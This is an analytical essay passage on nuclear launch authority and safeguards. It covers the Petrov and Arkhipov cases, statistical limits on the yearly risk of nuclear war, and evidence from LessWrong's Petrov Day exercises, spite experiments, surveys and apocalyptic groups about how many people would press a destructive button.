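6. Launch crews compare the message with a sealed card from a safe, unlock the missiles and turn their keys. Land-based missiles can leave about two minutes after the order arrives, and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can recall them.

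A president could also start this process with no attack under way. The order would pass through the same command centre, but officers would have time to ask questions.

### What the locks prevent

Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent anyone without the right code, including a thief or a mutinous crew, from detonating a warhead. The United States began fitting them in the 1960s, partly because it had stationed bombs in allied countries. Members of a congressional committee who toured NATO bases in 1960 had found American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a single American sentry.

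The two-person rule applies to the people who handle nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a warhead or its codes, and each person must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile control centre, both officers must turn their keys at the same time, so one disturbed officer can't launch a missile alone.

Neither safeguard stops a valid order from a reckless president. The launch message contains the unlocking codes, so a genuine message opens the lock whatever the president's reasons. Both officers check the same codes, which will match. They have almost no other information. According to Knight-Boyle, a crew in an underground bunker would not know why the president gave the order, or even whether the country was under attack.

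Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that past American reforms dealt with rogue commanders and accidents, while present proposals aim to prevent an unwise first strike. Technical safeguards against the first two dangers have largely worked, and most of the remaining danger comes from authorised use.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict behind these arrangements the "always/never dilemma" in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to go off otherwise. Measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. For example, a lock that stops thieves from using a weapon may also stop a loyal crew whose codes never arrived.

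The launch procedure for land-based missiles shows how American planners have dealt with this. A squadron of 50 missiles has five crews of two officers each, and any two crews can launch all 50. Knight-Boyle notes that six officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. If each officer independently had a 30% chance of refusing a valid order, any particular crew would turn both keys only 49% of the time, but at least two of the five crews would do so 80% of the time. The same procedure strictly guards against a launch before a valid order arrives, because rogue officers would need both a second crew and codes that they don't have.

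The organisation in charge of a lock can also weaken it to keep it from getting in the way. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the air force kept the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years to avoid delaying a launch. The air force has denied this.

The same conflict affects how long a president can wait. An enemy would know where land-based missiles are and could destroy them in their silos, so a president who wants to use them may have to launch before the first explosion. Ronald Reagan later wondered how anyone could apply reason with six minutes to decide about a blip on a radar screen. Dumbacher points out that a president may instead "ride out" an attack, because enough American forces would survive to retaliate. Waiting removes most of the danger from false alarms, but if the alarm is real, the country absorbs a nuclear strike before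 responding. Under another proposal, the president would decide during the attack but order the military to delay retaliation until a set time. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt this, because it might weaken deterrence and worry allies.

### How one person came to decide

Sole authority began as a way to prevent nuclear attacks. Harry Truman learned about the atomic bomb only after he became president in April 1945. The written order to use it on Japan cited the approval of the secretary of war and of George Marshall, the army chief of staff. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference". The day after Nagasaki was bombed, Groves reported that a third bomb would soon be ready. Marshall replied that nobody was to drop it on Japan without the president's express authority. Truman told his cabinet that he could not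 bear to wipe out another 100,000 people, including "all those kids".

In 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman refused to give custody of atomic bombs to the military because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. The bombs had no locks then, so whoever had one could use it. That September the National Security Council made the president's control official policy.

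The rule has hardly changed since then, but its defenders now argue mostly that one person can decide quickly enough to retaliate. Truman had wanted one civilian to decide so that nuclear use would be rare. His argument doesn't show that the president should be able to strike first without anyone else's agreement, since requiring a second civilian to agree would make use rarer still.

### Who could stop a president?

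According to the Congressional Research Service, the US president can ask military leaders for advice before ordering a nuclear strike, but they must then transmit and carry out the order. Military law also requires them to disobey an illegal order. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, would know enough to judge whether an order was legal. Disobeying a lawful order can bring five years in prison in peacetime or death in wartime.

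Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to order a strike, he would ask what was happening and whether vital national interests were at stake. He found it implausible that officers would simply comply, but conceded it was possible. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, worried more about a president who behaved erratically during a war. He said a strike that would kill seven million Russian civilians but demonstrably save 170 million Americans would count as proportionate and could be legal. Legal review is therefore more likely to stop an order that comes without warning than one given in a crisis, when a president has the most reason to order a strike.

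Officials have twice tried to add an informal safeguard. In 1974, when President Nixon was behaving erratically, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told the military to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out a nuclear order. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar request near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Both probably made a reckless launch less likely. But Knight-Boyle notes that officers further down the chain did not have to follow these instructions, and that Schlesinger and Milley might have had no legal way to stop an order even if they had heard of it in time. An official who could reliably block the president would also be a holder of a kind, able to disable the deterrent without any public mandate.

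### Other countries' arrangements

Lewis and Tertrais (2019) compare launch authority across the nuclear states in *The Finger on the Button*. Secrecy limits any such comparison, and official rules may not describe what would happen in a war. The public accounts differ mainly in who decides and what happens if that person is dead or unreachable:

| Country | Who can order use | If leaders are dead or unreachable |
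|---|---|---|
| United States | The president alone | Authority passes to the next legal successor |
| Russia | The president; the defence minister and chief of the general staff also have command briefcases | The Perimeter system can authorise a small crew to launch |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister or a chosen deputy | Submarine commanders open a sealed letter from the prime minister |
| India | A political council under the prime minister | The government says it has alternative chains of command for retaliation |
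| North Korea | The leader | A 2022 law calls for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system |

Russia's three briefcases may work as a voting rule, but nobody outside the system knows whether the president needs the other two officials to agree. India's council is a real step away from control by one person, at least on paper. India has also promised not to use nuclear weapons first and has traditionally kept many warheads apart from their missiles, so it has had less need to decide within minutes.

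British submarines have no permissive action links, the coded locks used on some nuclear weapons. Several crew members must cooperate to fire a missile, but they don't need a code from the shore. Britain therefore relies on the character and discipline of its crews, while the United States now relies partly on a lock. Nobody has ever launched one of these British missiles without orders, but the submarines have been on continuous patrol only since 1969, and less than sixty years without an unauthorised launch can't show that the risk is negligible.

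### Giving the order in advance

A leader who fears dying in a surprise attack can authorise others to retaliate. Eisenhower did this because American warning and communication systems were poor. In 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. In 1961 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned that a subordinate facing substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

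From 1957 to 1968, other standing orders, codenamed "Furtherance", called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. In October 1968 every senior adviser at a meeting urged Lyndon Johnson to change the orders, and he did. Later governments gradually withdrew delegated authority, apparently ending the last formal delegation in 1992. Submarine crews remained physically able to launch without an outside code until 1997.

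In the two-parameter survival model, delegation raises the number of holders during a crisis, when each is also more likely to press the button. It may still have lowered the total risk if it made a surprise attack look hopeless to the Soviet Union, but nobody can measure that effect. Kehler judged that American officials gradually decided the risks of delegation outweighed the benefits.

Soviet leaders had the same fear but chose a different solution, a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. *The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, describes it, drawing on interviews with people who worked on it. In a crisis, the leadership could authorise a launch in advance by switching the system on. A small crew in a deep bunker would then watch for the loss of all contact with the leadership and for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, detected by sensors for light, radiation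 and ground shock. If both occurred, the crew could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but the one they built kept people in the bunker. Perimeter may have made the world safer in one respect, because a leader unsure about a warning could switch it on and wait instead of launching at once. But its crew would have had to decide the fate of much of humanity from instruments and a dead telephone line. The Soviet Union also kept the system secret, so it couldn't deter a first strike on the leadership. A Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still in service.

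### Arkhipov and Petrov

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, the batteries were running down and the heat was terrible. *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Savranskaya, 2005) includes testimony from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intelligence team aboard. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Savitsky calmed down and surfaced after talking to the political officer and to Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

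The popular version, in which three officers voted and Arkhipov alone refused, goes beyond this evidence. Orlov described a conversation rather than a vote, and other submarine officers doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order. Arkhipov gave a different account in 1997, saying the worst moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it with blinding searchlights and fired nearby. He thought a captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack, dived and used the torpedo. All these witnesses spoke decades later. Their accounts give good reason to believe that B-59 was in a dangerous situation, but not that one man's veto prevented a nuclear war.

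The Petrov case is better documented, although it also depends heavily on one man's memory. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a secret centre south of Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. According to Hoffman, who interviewed him, Petrov told his superiors the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable, and the ground radars showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile exhaust.

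Petrov had no missiles to launch. If he had reported a real attack, several commanders and eventually Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, would still have had to believe it. They might have noticed the same problems he did. But they would have had less time and a confident report from an expert, and relations were very tense because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. The chance that a different report would have led to war could be anywhere from tiny to frighteningly high.

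Locks did not decide either outcome. As far as historians know, B-59's torpedo had no coded lock that required permission from Moscow, and a lock could not have corrected the satellite error that Petrov faced. Rules had mixed effects. The custom of consulting other officers probably helped on B-59, but Petrov had to set aside the system's warning. He later told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey, and that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education. Individual judgement mattered in both cases, but it was partly luck that these men were there. Four Soviet submarines with nuclear torpedoes had sailed towards Cuba, and Arkhipov happened to be aboard B-59.

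Some false alarms ended well for reasons that depended less on one person's judgment. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live American warning system and appeared on screens as a huge Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing. Knight-Boyle explains that American procedure still compares two sources that rely on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radars. This is a good remedy for false alarms that mislead every voter at once and so defeat a unanimous vote. A cloud that causes a false reading on an infrared satellite will not cause one on a radar, so the comparison can expose the error if leaders wait for the radar.

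### How little seventy-seven quiet years prove

The Soviet Union became the second state to test a nuclear bomb in August 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. Suppose the chance of one is r in every year. The chance of 77 quiet years is then (1 − r)^77. By the usual 95% standard, the record rules out values of r for which this chance is below 5%. Setting

(1 − r)^77 = 0.05

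gives r ≈ 3.8%. A yearly rate just under 4% is therefore compatible with everything that has happened, even though a civilisation facing that rate would have an even chance of nuclear war within 18 years.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 quiet years | Chance of 100 more |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 5% | 2% |
| 2% | 21% | 13% |
| 1% | 46% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 99% |

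The record is still some evidence for the lower rates. Someone who began by thinking that 0.1% and 1% were equally likely should now give 1% a probability of about a third, which leaves a lot of doubt between two rates with very different consequences. Ruling out a rate of 1% by the same standard would take about 300 years of peace, and ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000.

The limit for today's world is looser still, because more states have nuclear weapons now than in the past. Adding up the years each state has had them since 1949 gives roughly 500 state-years. If every state were equally likely to start a nuclear war, the record would rule out only a yearly chance above about 0.6% per state, or about 5% for nine states acting independently. This correction is rough, because real states differ and react to one another, but it shows that the past average may not apply now.

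Counting near misses does not lower the upper limit on the yearly chance of war. Suppose there have been twenty serious ones, none of which led to war. By the 95% standard, each could have had a 14% chance of doing so. Over 77 years, that again gives a yearly rate of nearly 4%. A long list of close calls may mean that the safeguards are good at catching errors, or that people have been lucky many times. To tell which, we would have to estimate the chance of war in each case, and B-59 and Petrov show how hard that is. The list is also incomplete, since states keep their worst mistakes secret.

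The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If every nuclear war killed everyone, anybody who looked back would find no nuclear wars, however high the risk had been. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this effect the "anthropic shadow". On the usual calculation, a record without nuclear war is twice as likely at a yearly rate of 0.1% as at 1%. If half of all nuclear wars would have left no observers, such a record is only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower rate, counting only histories that still contain observers. If every nuclear war would have left none, the record is equally likely at both rates and gives no evidence about which is correct.

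Philosophers disagree about this correction. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), Teruji Thomas argues that the historical record has no such bias. We could not have observed our own extinction, but we were still more likely to survive if the risk was low, so our survival is evidence of low risk. The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for a true red button, because most nuclear wars would probably leave survivors. Even without the correction, 77 years is a short record.

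A widely quoted estimate puts the risk that nuclear deterrence fails and destroys civilisation at about 1% a year. It appears in Scientific American's *Our Ethics Must Catch Up with Our Increasingly Powerful Technology*, an essay by the cryptographer Martin Hellman. Hellman asked hundreds of people how long deterrence would last before such a failure, to the nearest power of ten. Almost everyone thought ten years was too short and 1,000 too long, which left 100 years, or about 1% a year. He compares the situation to sitting beside a man in an explosive vest, whom anyone would run from even if he said not to worry because the only two buttons were with the presidents in Washington and Moscow.

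The method is very weak. People had only a few answers to choose from, and Hellman does not say they had any special knowledge. An answer of 100 years could mean anything from about 30 to 300 years, or a yearly rate from about 3% down to 0.3%. His figure only summarises opinion, but the record doesn't refute it, because a 1% yearly rate would have produced 77 quiet years almost half the time.

### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

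All of these calculations use the past to predict the future, but the conditions behind the record are changing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year, but Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a new treaty that included China.

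Hellman took hope from the fall in the world's nuclear arsenals from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to 14,000 when he wrote. The total has fallen further since then, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads, and SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years. China has about 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, although even 1,000 would be only about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile. Kristensen and Korda (2026) add in *World nuclear forces* that the end of New START ended the official data that Russia and the United States published under it. With China as a third rival, there are three pairs of countries that can misread each other instead of one, and each country now has less information about the others.

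The wider treaty system is weakening too. In May 2026 the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have agreed not to build nuclear weapons, became the third in a row to end without an agreed document. A year earlier, India had attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, though both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. SIPRI quotes Matt Korda's warning that, as some nuclear states become more authoritarian, nobody can assume their leaders will receive accurate data in a crisis or act rationally. Locks and voting rules do not protect against a leader whose subordinates are afraid to report bad news.

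Launch authority has changed much less. A Pentagon report in 2024 reaffirmed that the American president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher cites polling in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with this. Few members of Congress have supported bills to restrict a first strike, and she thinks the bills are unlikely to advance. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not artificial intelligence, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI so far mainly supports nuclear command, in areas such as maintenance and training, but secrecy makes this hard to check.

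On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. China has consistently refused to negotiate three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration was not binding.

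## How many people would press: experiments, surveys and cases

Governments carefully chose the small number of people who have held nuclear weapons, so the nuclear record is a poor guide to how a larger group would behave. The two-parameter survival model represents that behaviour with P, the chance that any one holder presses the button in a given year. Nobody can measure P for a real red button, but there are some clues from exercises and laboratory games in which people could destroy much smaller things, from surveys, and from the histories of people who hoped to end the world.

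### The Petrov Day exercises

Members of the forum LessWrong celebrate 26 September as Petrov Day, in honour of the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. Pace (2020), in *Honoring Petrov Day on LessWrong, in 2020*, describes a custom at some of the parties: a red button sits in view, and if anybody presses it, the party ends and everyone goes home without speaking. In 2019 the LessWrong team put a button on the website. They emailed personal launch codes to 125 users, any one of whom could take down the front page for a day, and said they would name anyone who did. In later years they changed the rules:

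| Year | Holders | Effect of a press | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 125 chosen users | LessWrong's front page goes down for 24 hours | No holder pressed |
| 2020 | About 270 chosen users | The same | One holder pressed after about three hours |
| 2021 | 100 chosen users on each of two forums | The other forum's front page goes down for the rest of the day | Nobody pressed |
| 2022 | Everyone above a falling score, eventually 1,504 users | LessWrong's front page goes down for the rest of the day, and the presser stays anonymous | The page went down twice |
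| 2024 | 10 volunteer "generals" | Up to about 300 willing participants lose the front page | Nobody launched |

No holder used a code in 2019, but other people tried to launch. According to *Follow-Up to Petrov Day, 2019* (2019), 102 logged-in users pressed the button and 18 of them submitted codes, none of which were real. Several did so before finding out what the button was for. A few accounts seem to have existed only for this purpose, including one called "bomb_presser". One holder posted fake codes on Facebook, and two people copied them into the site. Another holder invited other users to donate to charity in exchange for what he did with his code, but withdrew the offer when two holders objected.

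The holder who pressed in 2020 was tricked into it. He had asked online whether he should take the page down. Someone who saw the question then wrote to him from an account called "petrov_day_admin_account", claiming that the site would go down unless at least five people from a special group entered their codes within half an hour. He entered his about seven minutes later. He told Pace and the other users that it had seemed like a bit of fun and that he had never chosen to play. At least two of the site's administrators received the same message, so the trick was not careful. Pace's team had picked people they thought would not want to press, and they were probably right about this holder, but they had not considered how easily someone else could get him to do it.

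In 2021 the Effective Altruism Forum joined LessWrong's Petrov Day exercise. On each forum, 100 users were sent codes that could take down the other forum's front page, but nobody used them. Ruby (2021), in *Petrov Day Retrospective*, reports that 70 of the 100 Effective Altruism Forum users opened the email containing their codes, but only 30 of the 100 LessWrong users did, perhaps because of spam filters. At least half of the 200 users may therefore never have known that they could press the button.

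In 2022 the organisers let users launch anonymously. Users on LessWrong have a "karma" score, which rises when other people vote for what they write. At the start only users with more than 2,300 points could launch, and the requirement fell by about 100 points an hour. *Petrov Day Retrospective 2022* (2022) describes two mistakes by the organisers. Nobody could launch for the first hour, because the person in charge had forgotten to publish the code. A programming error also gave the button to everyone whose score was exactly zero, and one of them took the page down after less than three hours. The team restored the page, and about seventeen hours later an unknown user took it down again, when the requirement had fallen to 200 points.

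In 2023, instead of using a button, the team asked users to vote for the most important virtue of Petrov Day (Arnold, 2024, *2024 Petrov Day Retrospective*). The team then told voters that their choice was in the minority, but that they could decide the next year's theme alone by clicking a link. The first person to click had voted for avoiding actions that make the destruction of civilisation more likely. That choice had actually won the vote, but the team had sent the wrong message in a rush.

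The 2024 game resembled a nuclear standoff more closely. Two sides had five generals each, any of whom could launch alone, and the scoring gave them some reason to do it. Each side also had a player in Petrov's role, who received unreliable missile counts every hour and had to report whether an attack was under way. The generals soon promised to tell each other about any launch, and nobody launched. But while the website was down because of a bug, one of the two Petrovs asked a moderator to report an attack if the next count was above a certain number. Arnold and his colleagues later calculated that this would have produced a false alarm about 40% of the time. They had already cancelled that round, without knowing about the request. The same player said that once the generals had made their promises, he reported "all clear" whatever the count was. These reports were all correct, but he would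 have missed a real attack.

### How much the exercises prove

Between 2019 and 2021, organisers sent out about 595 codes. Only one person used theirs, after being tricked, and nobody pressed on their own initiative. That result rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate of voluntary pressing above about one in 200 per exercise. If two holders each had a one in 200 chance of pressing every year, the median survival time would be about 70 years. To rule out a rate above one in a million, organisers would need about three million refusals, which would take 15,000 years with 200 holders a year.

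The holders were also far from typical. A commenter on the 2019 exercise expected several presses because of the "Lizardman's constant", a joking name for the 4% or so of people who will agree with almost anything in a poll, including that lizard people run the world. If each of the 125 holders had a 4% chance of pressing, the chance that none would press was less than 1%. Someone replied that the constant comes from polls of the general public, while the organisers had selected the holders for trustworthiness. The result is the best evidence in the exercises that selection works, and a civilisation would presumably select its key holders too. But because the holders were selected, the results do not apply to a technology that anyone can use.

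Fear of the consequences may explain some of the restraint. The organisers of the first three exercises could identify anyone who pressed, and Ruby accepted that pressing might harm someone's job prospects. *Petrov Day Retrospective 2021* (2021) reports that one holder treated that year's exercise as a game until people warned her that pressing might lose her real opportunities. Several critics pointed out that Petrov had resisted pressure from his own side, whereas all the pressure in the exercise was to do nothing. The organisers had treated the trick in 2020 as a design failure, but a contributor to *How would you run the Petrov Day game* thought it was closer to what Petrov faced, because he too had received misleading information.

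The 2022 exercise removed the threat of exposure, and its organiser concluded that users with high karma seemed trustworthy. That day, 335 users with more than 300 karma were on the site, and the page stayed up until people with less karma could launch. However, a user with thousands of points could have waited until the threshold was low to avoid suspicion. For many Europeans, the hours when a score of 300 was enough fell in the middle of the night. In a comment on Ruby's *Petrov Day Retrospective* (2022), one user said that he and a friend had been "100% going to press the button" but lost interest after the first takedown because it was no longer fun. Without the programming error, the page might have gone down much sooner.

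As that comment shows, these exercises end when one person presses, so we also can't learn from them how many others would have pressed a few minutes later.

The most common objection is that the stakes were only symbolic. The front page would be down for only a day, and regular users could reach everything else on the site by other routes. One commenter wrote that dozens of drivers could run him over every day and none does, which impressed him more. Ruby answered that LessWrong cost about $1 million a year to run at market salaries, so a day of it was worth at least $2,700, and that the site shapes how people make important decisions.

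The objection is right, but it leaves open whether the exercises overestimate or underestimate P. Most people who would press for fun would stop if they believed that billions would die, so the exercises probably exaggerate the danger from curiosity and mischief. They provide no evidence about the people Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, because someone who wants billions to die has no reason to bother with a website. They are most informative about tricks and programming errors, which depend less on what is at stake. A holder who believes that pressing will save the site may be just as sincere as an officer who believes that a launch will save the country.

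### Destroying a stranger's money

Economists have studied spite in experiments with real money. In an early one, Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald (2001) let players pay to "burn" other players' winnings, and nearly two-thirds did so. But some players had received more money through luck or favouritism, so many of the burners may have been correcting what they saw as unfairness.

Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh removed most of that motive in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2009). Each of two players has some money and can destroy part of the other's, but gains nothing by doing so. In the open version of the game, players can see what the other has done. In the hidden version, the game also destroys some money at random, so players can't tell whether their partner was responsible for a loss. Players destroyed money in fewer than 10% of their decisions in the open version, but in almost 40%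 in the hidden one.

Fear of revenge may have restrained players in the open version, but it was not the only restraint. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2011), Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann had strangers play a game only once, so that nobody could retaliate. Destroying the other player's money now cost the destroyer a little as well. About 11% still did it openly, and about 26% did it when the loss could have been due to chance. Abbink and Herrmann suggest that nastiness has a moral cost, which people feel less when they can hide what they have done.

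We can't use these percentages to estimate how many people would press a real button. The players lost or destroyed only small sums, and the experimenter had put them in a room where destroying money was the only interesting thing to do. Many probably assumed that doing so was acceptable, as the holder did on LessWrong in 2020. There is also no sensible way to convert a percentage of decisions in one session into a yearly rate.

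The effect of concealment is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in both experiments, where the concealed rate was two to four times the open rate or more. If it does, people would be more willing to use weapons that are hard to trace, such as an engineered disease that might pass for a natural outbreak. With a red button, nobody would survive to blame the person who pressed it, so the only restraints would be the holder's conscience and the fear of being caught before the act. Good records of who has access can preserve that fear, but they can't deter a holder who expects to die with everyone else.

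### Agreeing that it should all burn

Surveys can reach far more people than laboratory experiments, and some of the answers are alarming. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux developed a scale to measure what they call the "need for chaos". Respondents say how strongly they agree with statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". In an early version of the research, from 2018, about 24% agreed with the statement "I think society should be burned to the ground". About 40% agreed that they could not help thinking "just let them all burn" about political and social institutions, and a similar share thought people should tear down those institutions and start over.

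The United States has more than 260 million adults, so 24% of them would be over 60 million people. If even one in a thousand of those had meant the statement literally, the country would have 60,000 people who wanted to commit arson and could easily get petrol and matches. That many would almost certainly have been noticed.

Most respondents were presumably using the statement to express anger, since agreeing with it in a questionnaire has no consequences. In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (2023), Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux wanted to explain why people spread such rumours, not to count potential murderers. They found that people with high scores were much more willing to share them. They think the need for chaos arises when people who care a great deal about status feel pushed to the margins of society. Such people hope to gain a higher position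 from the disorder, which they can do only if society survives it.

Another item on the scale, about fantasising that a natural disaster wipes out most of humanity and lets a small group start again, comes closer to the red button. But in this fantasy nature does the killing, and the person imagining it is one of the survivors. A later study by Arceneaux, Petersen, Osmundsen and others, with samples from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, found signs of two types among people with high scores. Some wanted to rebuild society, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. Only the second type has any obvious reason to press the button, and their survey answers don't show that they would.

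Even a survey that asked people directly whether they would press a button that killed everyone may greatly exaggerate how many want destruction and still miss the few who would carry it out. Suppose one person in a million would press it, and 4% of respondents say yes carelessly or as a joke. A survey of a million people would then produce about 40,000 false positives and one true one. Even that one person might answer no, since someone with a serious plan has good reason to hide it.

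### Public support for a nuclear strike

People may also press because they think the circumstances justify it. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino studied this in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). They asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and the resulting war had reached a stalemate. The United States could continue its invasion, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or drop a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. The strike would kill about 100,000 civilians.

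About 56% preferred the nuclear strike. When Sagan and Valentino raised the number of civilian deaths in the scenario to two million, about 48% still preferred it. In both versions, about 59% said they would approve if the president ordered it.

Respondents chose between only two courses of action and were told that the bomb would probably end the war, which no real adviser could promise. Approving of someone else's decision in a questionnaire is also much easier than giving an order. Someone who controls the bomb and knows the deaths will be real may be far more reluctant to use it than a respondent who reads about them on a screen. Truman, for example, was reluctant to use another atomic bomb after Nagasaki.

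Even so, this survey is more worrying than the ones about chaos. The respondents gave ordinary patriotic reasons for killing a great many foreigners. They did not hate humanity or enjoy destruction, and most would pass any psychological screening a government might use. Bombing one city falls far short of extinction, so the answers don't measure P for a red button. But they suggest that P for a nuclear weapon could rise very steeply in a losing war, and that public opinion might do little to limit it.

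### Torres's button test

Surveys can't find the people who would press on purpose, so some researchers begin with people who have talked about it or tried something similar. Torres uses the red button as a test, and calls anyone who would press it an omnicidal agent, meaning someone who wants to kill everybody.

This excludes most terrorists. A rebel who wants to free a country would not press the button, because it would kill the people the rebel hopes to free. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), Torres describes several kinds of people who might:

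| Type | Reason to press | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic believers | To bring about an end that their religion promises | James Ellison, who led an armed Christian sect in the United States and hoped that a race war would hasten the Second Coming |
| Ethicists | To end all suffering | Believers in a strict form of negative utilitarianism |
| Radical environmentalists | To save the Earth from humans | The Gaia Liberation Front, which calls for human extinction |
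| People with private grievances | Hatred of humanity | Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School, who wrote that he wanted to kill mankind |

Smart's ruler is one of the ethicists, a type long found mostly in philosophy journals. In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, after posting material that described bringing people into existence as wrong. He killed himself and injured four others. One case can't establish a rate, but it shows that someone can hold this kind of belief strongly enough to die for it.

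A careful count would find very few people who both wanted human extinction and acted on that wish, and not all of these examples qualify. Ellison wanted a war that his own side would win, so a button that killed everyone would have defeated his purpose. Harris probably comes closest, although a teenager's diary is poor evidence of what he would have done with a different weapon. The Gaia Liberation Front has published a great deal but, as far as anyone knows, has attacked nobody.

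The test can also underestimate the danger. Someone who would never press a button that killed everyone might press one that killed 99% of people, or one that was supposed to spare the faithful. If the weapon also killed the people it was expected to spare, everyone would die.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Writers on extinction mention the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo more often than any other example. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a final war was coming. The sect had thousands of followers, a lot of money and some trained scientists, and it set up its own weapons programme. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

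In *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that Aum's leader, Asahara, had gone from predicting the end of the world to trying to bring it about. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer came to a different view in *Terror in the Mind of God* after interviewing members, some of them in prison. They had expected outsiders to start a nuclear war, and believed that Aum would help them survive it and that they would then rebuild the world and hold power in Japan.

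Juergensmeyer's interviews are good evidence of what ordinary members believed, but weaker evidence about Asahara, who told only a small circle about his plans. People on trial for murder also have reasons to make their goals sound less terrible. But in both accounts, Aum expected to survive. By Torres's test, most of its members would not have pressed the button. Aum could still have been extremely dangerous with a weapon it believed would spare its own people.

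Before the subway attack, Aum had tried several times to use biological weapons, and nobody is known to have died as a result. Even its chemical attack killed far fewer people than it might have. Aum was rich, had laboratories, and had worked for years with surprisingly little interference from the police. A lone attacker with the same ambitions would probably have been less successful.

### Why so few attacks?

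In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman searched the record for groups with both the motive and the means to destroy humanity. They found some with the motive, but none that also had the means. They did find one way a weaker group might matter, which is that terrorists could sabotage a government mission to deflect an approaching asteroid. That would take much less skill than building a weapon of extinction, and somebody with the right access at the right time would hold destructive power without ever having owned a weapon.

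Researchers also have to be careful about taking violent groups at their word. Justin Meggitt argues in *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism* (2020) that the label "apocalyptic terrorism" produces many false positives. The Islamic State, for example, emphasised the end of the world more at some times than at others. Such talk can attract recruits or keep members loyal when things go badly, and not all members may believe it.

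All this is reassuring about present-day terrorists, but it is weaker evidence about P, which assumes that a person already has a button. *Who Should We Fear More*, by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020), helps to explain the difference by modelling a biological attack as a chain of steps. An attacker must have an idea, make it work, test it, avoid arrest and then operate on a large enough scale. Failing at any step ends the attempt. In their model, powerful attackers are rarer than weak ones but make up most of the risk, because they are much more likely to get through every step.

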